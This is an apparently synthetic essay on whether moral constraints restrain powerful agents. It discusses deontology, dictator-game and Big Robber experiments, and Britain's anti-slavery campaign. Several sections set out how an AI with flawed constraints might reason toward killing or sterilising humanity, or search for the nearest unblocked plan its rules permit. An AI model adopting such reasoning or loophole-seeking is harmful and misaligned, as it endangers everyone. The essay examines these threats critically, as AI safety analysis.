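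Nozick called an intrusion on someone's rights without their consent a border crossing, and he asked why we shouldn't allow all such crossings as long as the victim is fully compensated. One answer is that some crossings, such as assault, frighten everyone who might be next. Another is that letting people take first and compensate later favours whoever is strong enough to take, because the taker keeps all the gains from the exchange. Suppose an owner would sell his house for no less than £100,000 and a buyer would pay up to £150,000. If they bargain, they share the £50,000 difference. If the buyer may take the house and compensate the owner afterwards, he pays £100,000 and keeps the whole difference.

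Nozick does not settle whether side constraints are absolute or give way to prevent a moral catastrophe, a question he says he hopes largely to avoid. He is also unsure whom they protect. In *Constraints and Animals*, he argues that animals count for something, though he finds this difficult to prove, as he does the claim that people count. He imagines that snapping your fingers to some music would kill 10,000 contented cows. Most people would agree that you shouldn't snap your fingers, yet many would accept killing cows for a good enough purpose. Nozick considers the slogan "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", under which we may sacrifice an animal for a greater total benefit but may never sacrifice a person.

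He then asks whether there might be a similar line above us, so that the rule forbids sacrificing people only for other people, and beings far above us may sacrifice us as we sacrifice cows. He imagines visitors from another planet who say they have learned, through further stages of moral development they can't explain to us, that they may sacrifice us for their own good. We couldn't check this claim, but a farmer couldn't explain his reasons to a cow either. So even an agent that would never break an absolute constraint, however large the gain, might kill humans without violating it if it thinks the constraint protects only its equals.

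The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. He thought people would be right to resist them, out of something like loyalty to humanity. That loyalty may justify our resistance, but it gives the aliens no reason to stop.

### When enough is at stake

Moral theories with such constraints belong to deontology, which holds that our duties don't rest mainly on consequences. Strict versions forbid killing one innocent person even to save a million others. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) explains that many philosophers find this too hard to accept and instead adopt threshold deontology, which lets the constraint give way when the consequences of keeping it would be bad enough. This view agrees with most people's intuitions about ordinary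 cases, but it makes m finite again.

Suppose a moral rule against killing has a threshold: you may kill one person if doing so saves at least 1,000. If a killing had a one-in-ten-billion chance of benefiting 10²⁰ people in the distant future, the expected number of beneficiaries would be 10²⁰ / 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁰, or ten billion, which is ten million times the threshold. Raising the threshold would do little to prevent this.

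| Expected beneficiaries needed to justify one killing | Smallest chance of benefiting 10²⁰ people that would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 quadrillion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 trillion |
| 8 billion, about everyone now alive | 1 in 12.5 billion |

If the requirement is 1,000 beneficiaries for each person killed, a chance of one in 12.5 million would justify killing all eight billion people now alive.

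This argument assumes that the threshold depends on expected numbers and that a benefit to a future person counts as much as saving a life. A threshold deontologist could reject either assumption. She might ignore very small chances, but this would protect people mainly from weak agents, because a powerful enough agent could have a good chance of shaping the lives of 10²⁰ people. She might also count only people who would otherwise die, not people who would otherwise never exist. Many deontologists already believe that we have little or no moral reason to create happy people.

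The argument also depends on how much the killing itself would add, which may be much less than the whole future. Leaving Earth the sunlight it receives would take about 450 trillionths of the Sun's output. If the Sun's full output could support 10²⁰ people, Earth's share could support about 45 billion, or fewer than six for every person now alive. A requirement of 1,000 to one would therefore spare Earth. Settling more stars wouldn't change this, because Earth would still use the same amount of light.

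The danger is greater if an agent thinks people threaten the rest of its plans. If it believes humans have a one-in-ten-million chance of ruining a future for 10²⁰ people, perhaps by building a rival, killing everyone passes the 1,000-to-one test. Even then, the argument succeeds only if the agent has no gentler way to remove the threat. A very powerful agent will usually have one, so it should find the killing harder to justify this way than a weaker agent that feels threatened would.

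### Acts that might cross a boundary

An absolute constraint avoids the problem of thresholds but has trouble with risk. If the moral objection to crossing a boundary has weight m, we might give an act with a chance q of crossing it an expected objection of q × m. An absolute constraint makes m infinite, so q × m is infinite for every q above zero. This rule forbids driving to work, which carries some chance of killing a pedestrian, and nearly every other act.

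Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, discuss a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him. He is guilty if he means to kill them and innocent if he doesn't realise what he is doing, but nobody knows which. An absolutist about not killing innocent people could forbid the shot unless she is certain that he is guilty, but she is almost never certain of anything. If she allowed it whenever there was any chance that he was guilty, her constraint would hardly ever apply. The obvious compromise is to forbid the shot if the chance that he is innocent exceeds some cutoff.

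But it is hard to say where to set the cutoff. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks how an act could be perfectly acceptable with a 27% chance of breaking a promise and strictly forbidden at 28%. A cutoff can also permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. Suppose the cutoff is 10% and two skiers on separate slopes each have an 8% chance of being innocent. The rule allows you to shoot either one. If you shoot both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so the rule forbids shooting both.

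This problem gets worse as an agent does more. A 1% cutoff would allow each of 1,000 acts with an independent 0.5% chance of killing an innocent person, but together the acts would have a more than 99% chance of killing somebody. Applying the cutoff to everything the agent will ever do would prevent this, but the agent would use up its allowance after two or three such acts.

Tarsney tries to derive the cutoff from a weak principle of rational choice. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. For example, a bet that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads, because both win half the time and the first pays more. In his main example, you have tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise has infinite positive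 value, and breaking one has infinite negative value. If you made no promise, the game is worth 20 to you and painting is worth 5. Painting is worth at least 20 only if you made the promise, and the game is worth at least 20 only if you didn't. So painting dominates exactly when the chance that you promised is at least one half.

This gives a reason for the cutoff, but one half is much too high for an agent that could kill everyone. In this simple case, the argument doesn't rule out an act with a 49% chance of violating an absolute duty. An agent also can't use a cutoff to judge which of two forbidden acts is worse. As D'Alessandro points out, an AI that must cause either 1,000 deaths or human extinction should cause the 1,000 deaths.

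McKerlie (2020), in *Rights and Risk*, attributes to Nozick the suggestion that rights alone don't provide a principled line between acceptable and unacceptable risks, although McKerlie thinks the argument can be answered. Nozick considered letting people take some risks if they compensated anyone they harmed. That works for a driver who breaks a fence, but people who are killed can't be compensated, and a sufficiently dominant agent could refuse to compensate anyone else it harmed.

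### The nearest plan that the rule does not name

Even if an engineer solved these problems, a rule would still apply only to the acts it describes. Yudkowsky objects that an AI will look for the nearest plan its rules don't forbid, which is known as the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. Such a plan would use acts the rules don't name, for which m is zero no matter how high the rules set it for other acts.

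A more powerful agent is more likely to find a gap in a moral rule because it can search through more plans. Suppose a rule fails to prohibit one harmful plan in 10,000, and that these failures are independent. If an agent finds 100 harmful plans that serve its goal better than any harmless plan, there is about a 1% chance that the rule permits at least one of them. If it finds 100,000, the rule will almost certainly permit some, and the agent will choose whichever of those best serves its goal.

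People could exploit the gaps too. One commenter on *Being nicer than Clippy* thought boundaries were especially vulnerable to this because they work by blocking things. The commenter imagined someone making vast numbers of the simplest entity whose boundaries an AI has to respect, so that every copy would have a claim on the AI's protection. The commenter also expected people to claim boundary violations to get the AI's help with whatever they wanted.

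Yudkowsky's objection is convincing if the agent wants the forbidden result and only the rule stands in its way, but much less so if the agent doesn't want to harm people. A faithful husband doesn't search his marriage vows for a loophole that would allow an affair. He might still misjudge what would hurt his wife, but he isn't trying to hurt her.

### Agents that care about more than results

Steven Byrnes thinks an AI could be more like the husband. He distinguishes agents that care only about the state of the world in the distant future from agents that also care about other things, such as following norms. He believes an AI could care enough about results to invent technology and improve itself, and still have a preference for following norms that survives its own reflection. He offers humans as an example. An engineer may want very much to cure a disease and still refuse to experiment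 on her neighbours.

The engineer example shows that one mind can hold both kinds of preference, which is enough to refute the claim that competence requires ruthlessness. It doesn't show that the preference for norms would survive in a mind with far more power, or after much longer reflection. The engineer probably couldn't get away with experimenting on her neighbours, and she hasn't had a million years to reconsider her objection to it.

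Byrnes also concedes that mixed preferences may be a disadvantage in competition. If one agent cares only about the distant future and another also cares about norms, then, other things being equal, the future will look more like what the first agent wants. The first agent can keep its promises when a good reputation is useful and break them when it expects to get away with it, while the second gives up those opportunities. Byrnes is unsure how decisive this is, and allows that the disadvantage might disappear if AI systems could read each other's code. An agent that had already defeated its rivals could keep its scruples without being outcompeted, but a ruthless agent may be more likely to reach that position.

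### Whether a constrained AI would be safe

D'Alessandro argues that an AI might be very dangerous even if engineers could give it strict duties not to harm people. The argument starts from the principle, which many deontologists accept, that the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing a similar benefit. Anyone who creates a child causes all the pains of that child's life as well as its pleasures. If the pleasures don't greatly outweigh the pains, the principle forbids having the child, even if its life would be good overall. An AI that accepted this argument would see human extinction as the morally best outcome.

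An AI with a duty not to harm people might conclude, on reflection, that creating a person harms them. It might then only refuse to help anyone have children. But suppose it expects people to use it to settle the galaxy, which would make it responsible for creating perhaps 10²³ people. Some philosophers think we should violate a few rights now if that is the only way to prevent ourselves from violating many more later. If the AI agreed, it might kill everyone alive to keep itself from committing what it considers the far greater wrong of creating those people.

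An AI that refused to commit any serious wrong could still look for permissible ways to reach the same result. It might be persuasive enough to convince a small group of leaders to end human reproduction, or it might buy up a large share of the world's resources and refuse to sell them at prices parents could afford. Both would be cases of the nearest unblocked strategy, although this AI would be acting from a moral principle.

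Other kinds of deontology also have problems. Some philosophers deny that more deaths are worse than fewer, and one proposal is to choose whom to save by flipping a coin weighted by the number of people in each group. D'Alessandro calculates that if an AI used this rule to choose between human extinction and the death of half the population, it would have a one-in-three chance of choosing extinction.

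Libertarian deontology, the kind closest to liberal ethics, does somewhat better. It mainly forbids using people or interfering with them without their consent. Creating a child may harm it without using it in a forbidden way, so the argument against having children is weaker here, although some libertarians accept it. But the theory has trouble with someone who buys the whole supply of a vital resource, or a hobbyist who makes a deadly virus in his garage. To stop them, it would have to restrict what people do with their own property, which is the freedom it was meant to protect.

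These arguments succeed against an AI that is certain of a few principles and follows them whatever they imply. Most people don't behave like this. Someone who found that her moral theory recommended extinction would probably decide that the theory was wrong. D'Alessandro thinks we can't rely on an AI to do the same, but its response would depend on how people build it. An AI that learned morality from millions of human judgements might also reject the theory. D'Alessandro also doubts that adding an absolute ban on catastrophic harm would solve the problem, because the ban would face the same difficulties with risk. When safety and morality conflict over great risks of catastrophe, he would put safety first, partly because people can usually undo a safety measure but not extinction.

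### Whether humans would do better

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks what happens if we apply Yudkowsky's reasons for fearing AI to human beings. Yudkowsky holds that an agent whose values differ even slightly from ours could make the future worthless if it were powerful enough. Two sets of values may agree on all the options people usually have, but a powerful agent searches among far stranger options, and the best of these by one set of values may be worthless by the other. Scott Alexander compares this to San Francisco's trains. Several lines share a track across the city, so you can take any of them for a trip within it, but they end in towns far apart.

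Some humans already disagree about values in the ways that Yudkowsky thinks would ruin the future. He says the future would lose its value if people spent eternity repeating one perfect experience, or lived in machines that gave them pleasant illusions. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with such a future. Classical utilitarians want as much pleasure as possible, and negative utilitarians care only about preventing suffering. Both give to charity and oppose torture, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might remove all life from it to prevent suffering.

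One could reply that people would agree if they thought for long enough. Yudkowsky has argued that even a psychopath shares our moral frame of reference if, when fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care about others. Carlsmith calls the idea that people's values would converge a convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. Without that claim, the argument leads each of us to distrust everyone else with power, and even our own future selves, since reading a book or falling in love might change what we value.

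Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He thinks many humans would use great power much better than a paperclip maximiser would, both by not killing everyone and by making the future a good place to live. But he offers this as opinion, without evidence about people who had such power. He also thinks the argument makes the problem look less like one of values and more like one of the balance of power. People have never needed identical values to live together, partly because nobody could impose theirs on everyone else.

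A commenter under the essay suggested that humans might remain compatible even if their values differ. If part of what Ann wants is for Ben to get what he wants, she doesn't need to share his tastes, and her greater power would help him. This is a good reply to the fear that human values will drift apart, because it ties Ann's values to Ben's. Liberal ethics creates a weaker tie, since it requires her only to leave Ben in control of his own domain. But both replies assume that Ann will still care about Ben, or about his boundaries, after gaining power and reflecting for a very long time.

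Wei Dai doubts that we could know whether anyone's moral constraints would survive great power and long reflection. In the discussion of *Being nicer than Clippy*, another commenter suggested that we only need to find one trustworthy person or group, whose values an AI could then extend through long reflection. Dai asked how we would know that the people were really altruistic and that this process wouldn't corrupt their values. The other commenter wondered how many seemingly idealistic people in history had kept power because they had only pretended to be idealists. If many had, power may corrupt sincere people less than history suggests, but sincere people are also harder to identify. Experiments that let people take from others unpunished can test some of this, though only with small amounts of power.

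A commenter under *An even deeper atheism* believed that somebody might exist who could safely hold absolute power, but we would have no way to identify that person in advance. Another reader doubted that anyone should trust even themselves with it, and knew of no way to make moral progress except among equals, people who have no great power over each other. If that is right, a ruler with a thousand years to reflect may reason worse than an ordinary person arguing with friends, because nobody around him can safely tell him he is wrong.

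## What people do when they can take from others unpunished

Economists can study unpunished taking by giving a person control over a stranger's money for a few minutes. In the experiments that come closest to removing punishment and reputation, the stranger cannot resist, retaliate or find out who took the money. The expected punishment pL is then close to zero, so the inequality G > pL + m reduces to G > m, meaning that a person takes the money if its value to her exceeds the strength of her moral objection. Such experiments can come close to measuring m, which is hard to infer from behaviour when neighbours and police are watching.

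### Giving and taking

Most of this work grew out of the dictator game. One participant, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much to pass to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. A purely selfish dictator would pass nothing. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) reports that usually more than 60% of dictators pass something, and that the average gift is about 20% of the money. Many economists concluded that people care about fairness even towards strangers who cannot reward or punish them.

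However, the game measures generosity, and a dictator who keeps everything has taken nothing from the other player. Studying restraint requires giving people the chance to take. List recruited nearly 200 student dictators at the University of Maryland and put them in a different room from the people they were paired with. Both players had $5, and the dictator had another $5 that she could share. Some dictators could only give. Others could also take $1 of the other player's money, and a third group could take all $5. In a final version, both players first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour.

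| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave anything | Average transfer to the other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give, or take up to $5, after both had worked | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

A negative average means that dictators took more than they gave. In the third version, the median dictator took $4.50 and left the other player with 50 cents. List also describes an earlier experiment in which Nicholas Bardsley found that people give less when they can also take a little.

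If dictators in the first version had given because they disliked being richer than the other player, the chance to take shouldn't have stopped them, since they could still have given the same amount. List suggests that they were responding to how each choice looked. Keeping all the money seems mean when the only alternative is to share it, but decent enough when they could also take the other player's money. List also notes that dictators are almost purely selfish when the game is anonymous and the instructions are neutral. Part of their usual generosity therefore looks more like fear of disapproval than guilt, and that fear weakens when nobody can see what they do.

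The last row is more encouraging for liberal ethics. When both players had worked for their money, 31 of the 47 dictators gave the stranger nothing and took nothing from her, much as a liberal leaves Jim alone with his television. Only 13 took anything, significantly fewer than when the money was a gift from the experimenter. The dictators had the same power and went equally unpunished in both versions, but the other player had a better claim to money she had earned, and most dictators respected that claim.

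We can't tell whether that respect would hold for larger sums, because the dictators gave up at most $5. List's other results suggest that many people would take money if the sum were large enough. Nearly twice as many people took $5 when they could as took $1 when that was the limit. List interprets this to mean that, if taking feels equally wrong whatever the amount, more people would set aside their moral objection for $5 than for $1. A student who leaves $5 alone might take more than $8, or might refuse any sum, and her choice would look the same in either case.

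### One robber and sixteen victims

Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Jaume García-Segarra and Alexander Ritschel raised the stakes with an experiment called the Big Robber game, which Ritschel describes in his doctoral dissertation. They recruited 640 students at the University of Cologne for 20 sessions of 32 people. Half the people in each session were robbers and half were victims, although the instructions called them only "Type I" and "Type II". Each robber chose whether to take 50%, 33%, 10% or none of what the 16 victims had earned that day. At the end, the experimenters drew one robber at random and carried out that robber's choice. Nobody could rob a robber, victims could not retaliate, and everyone collected their money alone in a separate room.

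The design makes large stakes affordable because the robber's gain comes from the victims' earnings and adds nothing to the experimenters' costs. A robber who took half could expect about €100. Victims and robbers had earned about €11 each on average by playing a series of ordinary two-person games, including the dictator game.

Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues (2024), in *From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle*, repeated the robbery online with 119 student robbers at the University of Innsbruck. Each player received a fixed sum at the start instead of earning it in games. The table shows what the robbers chose in both experiments.

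| Share of the victims' money taken | Expected gain in Cologne | Cologne (320 robbers) | Innsbruck (119 robbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about €100 | 180 (56%) | 81 (68%) |
| 33% | about €66 | 86 (27%) | 25 (21%) |
| 10% | about €20 | 47 (15%) | 13 (11%) |
| Nothing | €0 | 7 (2%) | 0 |

The two sets of choices do not differ significantly. In Cologne, men and women chose alike, and so did students of economics and of other subjects. The robbers whom the experimenters drew took an average of €67, and someone lost money in each of the 20 sessions. *Selfish to the Masses*, a short account for general readers, reports that some participants told the experimenters they would have liked to take more than half.

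People with an absolute side constraint against taking other people's money would have chosen the bottom row, and almost nobody did. But 140 of the Cologne robbers took only part of what they could have. Those who took a third gave up roughly €34 if the draw favoured them, and those who took a tenth gave up about €80. They seem to have weighed a moral objection against a gain, as in the inequality, with the weight varying a good deal from person to person.

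The same robbers behaved normally towards a single partner. As dictators, they gave away 21% on average, close to the usual figure for students. In the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing, they offered 42%, also a typical amount. The robbers who took half the victims' money were less generous throughout. As dictators, they had given 1.3 points out of 10, while the rest had given 3.2. Individuals therefore differ in how much weight they give to others, and the difference persists across games. This modestly supports robust restraint, because it suggests that m depends partly on the person and not only on the situation.

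One of the other games, the trust game, resembles the puzzle of Parfit's hitchhiker. The first player sends money to the second, the experimenter doubles it, and the second decides how much, if any, to send back. The first player breaks even only if the second returns half. The Cologne robbers returned 18% of what they received, so a driver who could predict their behavior would have refused most of them a ride. Even the robbers who took less than the maximum returned only 26%.

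### Sharing with one person and robbing sixteen

Ritschel shows that a person can share with one partner and rob a crowd without any change in her values. He imagines someone who cares about money but dislikes having more than an equal share. Suppose she has x out of a total of C, in a group of n people. Her satisfaction is

x − 25(x/C − 1/n)²

The second term is a penalty that grows the further her share is from an equal one. In a dictator game she divides 10 units between herself and one partner. In the larger game she and 16 others have 10 units each, and she may take as much as she likes from all the others.

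| Choice | Her own money | Penalty | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits 10 evenly with one partner | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Keeps 7 and gives 3 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Keeps all 10 | 10 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| Takes half from each of 16 people | 90 | 5.5 | 84.5 |
| Takes everything from each of 16 people | 170 | 22.1 | 147.9 |

She gives away 3 units when she has one partner, but when she has 16 victims she takes all she can, half of what they own. Taking that much troubles her slightly less than keeping all 10 units from one partner would, because her share of the total ends up a little closer to an equal one. Her gain has risen from a few units to 80, so G in the inequality has grown greatly while m has hardly changed. This is a clear case of contingent restraint, and it would be a serious problem in a ruler, whose possible gain rises with the number of people he can tax or dispossess.

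If she instead minded each victim's loss separately, both her total objection and her gain would be 16 times as large with 16 victims as with one, so she would rob the group only if she would also rob one person. Liberal ethics calls for this kind of objection, because each victim has a domain of his own and each loss is a separate wrong.

Ritschel fitted several standard models of this kind to how participants had played the dictator game. When participants could take from others, they took somewhat less than the models predicted. Perhaps some of them objected to taking itself, which a penalty for inequality doesn't account for.

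The experiment can't establish that people are kind to individuals and ruthless to crowds, because the two decisions differed in several ways. The dictator in Cologne had 10 points, worth €3.50, and decided how much to give to one partner. The robber decided how much to take from 16 victims and could gain about €100. Separating the effects of these differences would require varying the number of victims while keeping the robber's gain the same. List's experiment suggests that people can be ruthless to a single person, at least with money that nobody has earned, since about half of the dictators who could take $5 of such money from one person took nearly all of it.

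### What people expected of each other

The robbers also guessed how much others would take. Those who took half of the victims' money expected the average robber to take 41%. Those who took a third guessed 33%, those who took a tenth guessed 26%, and the seven who took nothing guessed 17%. People may assume that others behave as they do, or they may take more because they believe that everyone does. If the second explanation is right, people find it harder to restrain themselves when they have a cynical view of human nature, and their restraint depends on what they hear about others.

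In Innsbruck, Bachler and colleagues also asked the victims, who were all students, to guess how much people would take. The victims expected students to take less than students actually took, and wrongly expected finance professionals to take more than students. Carlsmith limited his claim about ethics to human liberals as they currently understand themselves, but these students thought too well of people like themselves even though they were paid for accurate guesses.

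In Cologne, participants who took the maximum decided in 35 seconds on average and the others in 42. Ritschel read this as a sign that the greediest had struggled less with their consciences, but Bachler and colleagues found no such difference. Ritschel's tests of whether robbing made people feel guilty were also inconclusive. Among those who took the maximum, women who had already chosen to rob gave more in the dictator game than women who had not yet faced the choice, while men, if anything, tended to do the opposite. With so many comparisons between small groups, some differences will appear by chance.

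### Professionals and pairs

Students are young and few have held power over anyone, so Bachler and colleagues ran a second version with 222 students and 186 finance professionals from several EU countries, including portfolio managers and salespeople. Robbers could now take from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. The experimenters paid professionals three times as much per point, so students could gain up to €100 and professionals up to €300.

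When they decided alone, students took an average of 69% of the victims' money and professionals took 64%. The professionals were older, and far more of them were men. The researchers analysed the data in 960 ways, most of which adjusted for differences such as age, sex and politics. The gap between the groups was statistically significant in only 14 of these analyses. Experience in a trade that handles other people's money seems to have made little difference, at least in this game.

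People in powerful jobs may differ from everyone else. *Economic Preferences and Personality Traits Among Finance Professionals and the General Population* (Holmén, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2023) found only a few differences after adjusting for people's social and economic circumstances, but the professionals were less trustworthy, more competitive and higher in psychopathy. Finance professionals are also a poor guide to how political leaders behave. People who fight their way to the top of a state have passed through a much harsher selection, which may favour those who care least about what they do to others.

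Bachler and colleagues also tested a safeguard common in financial firms, which is to require two people to approve a decision in the hope that each will restrain the other. Robbers decided once alone and once with a partner. The partners could discuss the decision by text chat and had to agree. Pairs of students took 69% and pairs of professionals took 67%. Deciding together made no detectable difference in any of the 960 analyses.

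This result weakens the hope that conscience becomes more effective when people share power. However, both partners in each pair could be paid, so the second person was closer to an accomplice than to an inspector. Firms usually want the second signature to come from someone who wouldn't profit from fraud. The experiment gives little evidence about how a general or a judge would act if they had nothing to gain by going along with a crime.

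### From a hundred euros to a country

*Selfish to the Masses* concludes that "the roots of corporate scandals are in all of us". This claim is broader than the experiment supports. Executives who commit fraud break the law and deceive people who trust them, but the students in Cologne broke no rule, and their victims knew from the start that a robber might take part of their earnings.

The harm to each victim was also slight. Someone who lost half of an average €11 lost about €5.50. A student who takes that from 16 people might be horrified by the thought of evicting one of them, let alone killing him. These results don't show how much m weighs when the boundary is a person's home or body, which are the boundaries people most fear rulers and machines will cross.

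The small harm doesn't entirely excuse the robbers, because their expected gain was small too. Each had a one in 16 chance of being drawn, so taking half was worth only about €6 on average. Someone who cared only about harm might still excuse them, because the victims' risk was equally small. But the low odds wouldn't weaken the objection for someone who thinks choosing to steal is wrong in itself, and nearly everyone chose to take something.

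To raise the stakes, some researchers have run experiments in poor countries, where a modest research budget can offer people a great deal of money. Ritschel reports that people in those experiments still treated others fairly. But two of the experiments he cites used ultimatum games, in which the other player can refuse an offer and leave both with nothing. People may offer more partly to avoid a refusal, so these two experiments are better evidence of how people treat rough equals than of how they use power over the helpless.

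People may behave either better or worse in the laboratory than they do outside it. Participants knew that the experimenters would record their choices, and some may have taken less for that reason. A dictator with a loyal secret police can hide far more than a student can. On the other hand, a robber in an experiment who never meets her victims has no friendship to lose and never sees their disappointment, while people outside the laboratory usually know those they could most easily cheat. Ritschel mentions work by Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, who found only low correlations between how people played such games and how the same people behaved in everyday situations.

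The most important factor may be permission, since an experimenter offered participants the victims' money and listed taking it among the acceptable choices. Many participants may have thought that the money wasn't the victims' yet, or that a robber who took it was just playing well. List's students were much more restrained with money that the other player had earned by working. No experiment described here combined earned wages, many victims and a prize of €100, so we don't know whether ordinary people would leave a crowd's money alone if it clearly belonged to the crowd.

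This is a reason to discount the Big Robber results when predicting how most people would behave, because few of us have an authority to tell us that theft is allowed. The reason is much weaker for rulers. A government that wants a minority's land can pass a law that makes the land available, appoint officials to announce it and tell everyone that the owners never had a proper claim. Its soldiers and clerks would then face a choice much like the one in Cologne, because an authority would already have presented taking as an option.

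## Whether states hold back when it costs them

A state can gain far more by crossing a boundary than anyone in an experiment can. It also decides through ministers, voters and soldiers, who may hold back for different reasons. Evidence about those reasons comes from Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945, and the decline of territorial conquest over the same period. In each case, strong states gave up something they could have taken or paid to stop others from taking it. But they also had selfish reasons that could explain part of what they did.

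### Britain and the slave trade

In 1807, Britain banned its citizens from trading in slaves. For the next sixty years, it used warships, treaties, bribes and threats to try to stop everyone else as well. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) calls this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. The paper counts a policy as costly moral action only if a government justifies it on moral grounds and the policy leaves that country's citizens worse off on balance.

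Britain had a great deal to lose. British ships carried 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805 and 1806. Kaufmann and Pape estimated each type of financial loss to Britain as a yearly share of national income, averaged over 1808 to 1867.

| Source of loss | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, legal and diplomatic costs | 0.05% |
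| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| The slave trade itself, including supplies for traders | 0.55% |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Published total | 1.78% |

The rows actually add up to 1.95%. The difference equals the row for exports to West Africa, perhaps because those exports overlap with the supplies for slave traders in the row above. Even at the lower figure, the campaign cost Britain slightly more than one year's income, spread over sixty years. By comparison, rich countries' untied foreign aid averaged 0.23% of national product between 1975 and 1996.

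Only 0.05% went on the ships, courts and diplomacy. Most of the rest is business that Britain lost by no longer buying slaves and working them in its colonies, and its size depends on guesses about how that business would have grown. Giving up this income also isn't generosity in the usual sense, because Britain had no right to it. In the inequality G > pL + m, these losses are G, the gain that Britain gave up. The patrols were a different kind of sacrifice, because they protected people from other countries' traders. They also contributed to about 5,000 British deaths, mainly from disease, which Kaufmann and Pape compare with 55,000 deaths in a country the size of the United States in the 1990s.

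Many people have suspected that Britain had a selfish motive for so expensive a policy. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that the sugar islands were already in decline and that ending slavery served British capitalism. Walvin, in *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?*, reports that a general consensus in favour of the economic explanation has formed this century. Specialists are less convinced. Seymour Drescher replied to Williams in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had given up a business that was still thriving, and Kaufmann and Pape, citing Drescher and others, call the idea that the islands were already declining discredited.

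The timing supports Drescher. The West Indies' share of British overseas trade peaked at 21% between 1803 and 1807, just as Parliament was moving towards abolition. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the British islands, while it more than tripled in competing slave economies. The islands' decline came after Britain had cut off their supply of slaves.

Self-interest still played some part. According to Hurst's *Remembering Abolition*, the lawyer James Stephen persuaded the prime minister, William Pitt, that abolition could help Britain against France by letting it claim a right to search ships in the Atlantic. By the 1830s, falling sugar prices had also ruined many planters' fortunes, so emancipation threatened less wealth than before. But Kaufmann and Pape think the talk of national interest fooled nobody when Parliament passed a partial ban in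 1806, and they find no material benefit to Britain that came close to the costs.

### Whose conscience it was

The Victorian historian W. E. H. Lecky counted the crusade against slavery among the "three or four perfectly virtuous acts" in the history of nations. According to a review quoted by The Victorian Web, Davis, a historian of slavery, thinks Lecky was basically right. But hardly anyone acted against slavery for decades after most Britons had come to think it immoral. Kaufmann and Pape find that most already held this view by the middle of the eighteenth century, because slavery violated a right to liberty that all men had.

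The people who did act were mostly Protestant Dissenters, such as Baptists, Quakers and Methodists, who felt alienated from the Church of England. The law barred Dissenters from universities and various public offices. They saw the planters, the aristocracy and the official Church as one corrupt establishment, so they considered fighting slavery abroad part of reforming England. They persisted despite the estimated cost because they thought the nation's soul was at stake.

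They were also afraid, because many of them believed that God punishes whole nations. James Stephen, who had offered Pitt a weapon against France, also told the public to look to Africa and the West Indies for the sources of God's wrath. In the inequality, divine punishment belongs in pL with other punishments. But only someone who already thinks slavery is wrong will expect God to punish it, so the fear depended on a moral conviction, which it then made much stronger. Without that fear, an unbeliever with the same principles might have signed a petition but kept buying sugar.

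Committed abolitionists never came close to a majority. Before 1807, their leader in Parliament, William Wilberforce, could count on only about thirty members of the House of Commons. They succeeded because politicians who didn't share their zeal found them useful, an arrangement that Kaufmann and Pape call a "saintly logroll". In 1807, the ruling class could improve its reputation by giving in to a popular cause that didn't threaten its power at home. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21% of voters. The two main parties were never more than 16 percentage points apart in the elections from 1835 to 1857, so a party that offended the Dissenters could easily lose office.

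In 1841 the Whig government tried to admit cheaper sugar grown by slaves. Thirty-three of its own members deserted it, and it fell. Voters' moral objections to slavery had become a political risk, so even a minister who cared nothing about Africans had to support abolition to keep his job.

A newer study by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan gives more weight to conviction inside Parliament. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), they examined the votes on ending the naval patrols, which used more than 14% of the fleet at their height, and found that ideology was the main factor behind support for the patrols. This is compatible with the saintly logroll, because voters may have elected members who held the right ideology, but it makes it harder to believe that most of those members were only pretending.

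### Where the British campaign gave way

Britain's opposition to slavery was selective from the start. More than 700,000 people were still enslaved in the British West Indies when the ban on the slave trade took effect, and History of Parliament's *The West India Interest and the Parliamentary Defence of Slavery, 1823-33* (2020) points out that Britain added to its slave colonies a few years later by annexing Trinidad and Demerara. When Parliament voted for emancipation in 1833, it gave £20 million, about 5% of national output, to the slave owners, who numbered some 45,000 according to New Statesman. The freed people received no compensation, and most had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

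Most abolitionists opposed the payment because they denied that anyone could own a person. Parliament approved it largely because its upper-class members did not want to set a precedent against private property. Respect for property, which is central to liberal ethics, therefore protected people who had been violating other people's boundaries. Marginal Revolution defends the payment as the only practical and peaceful way to end slavery, and that may be right. If so, the planters were paid because they had the power to obstruct emancipation, while the slaves, who had a much better claim to compensation, could not demand any.

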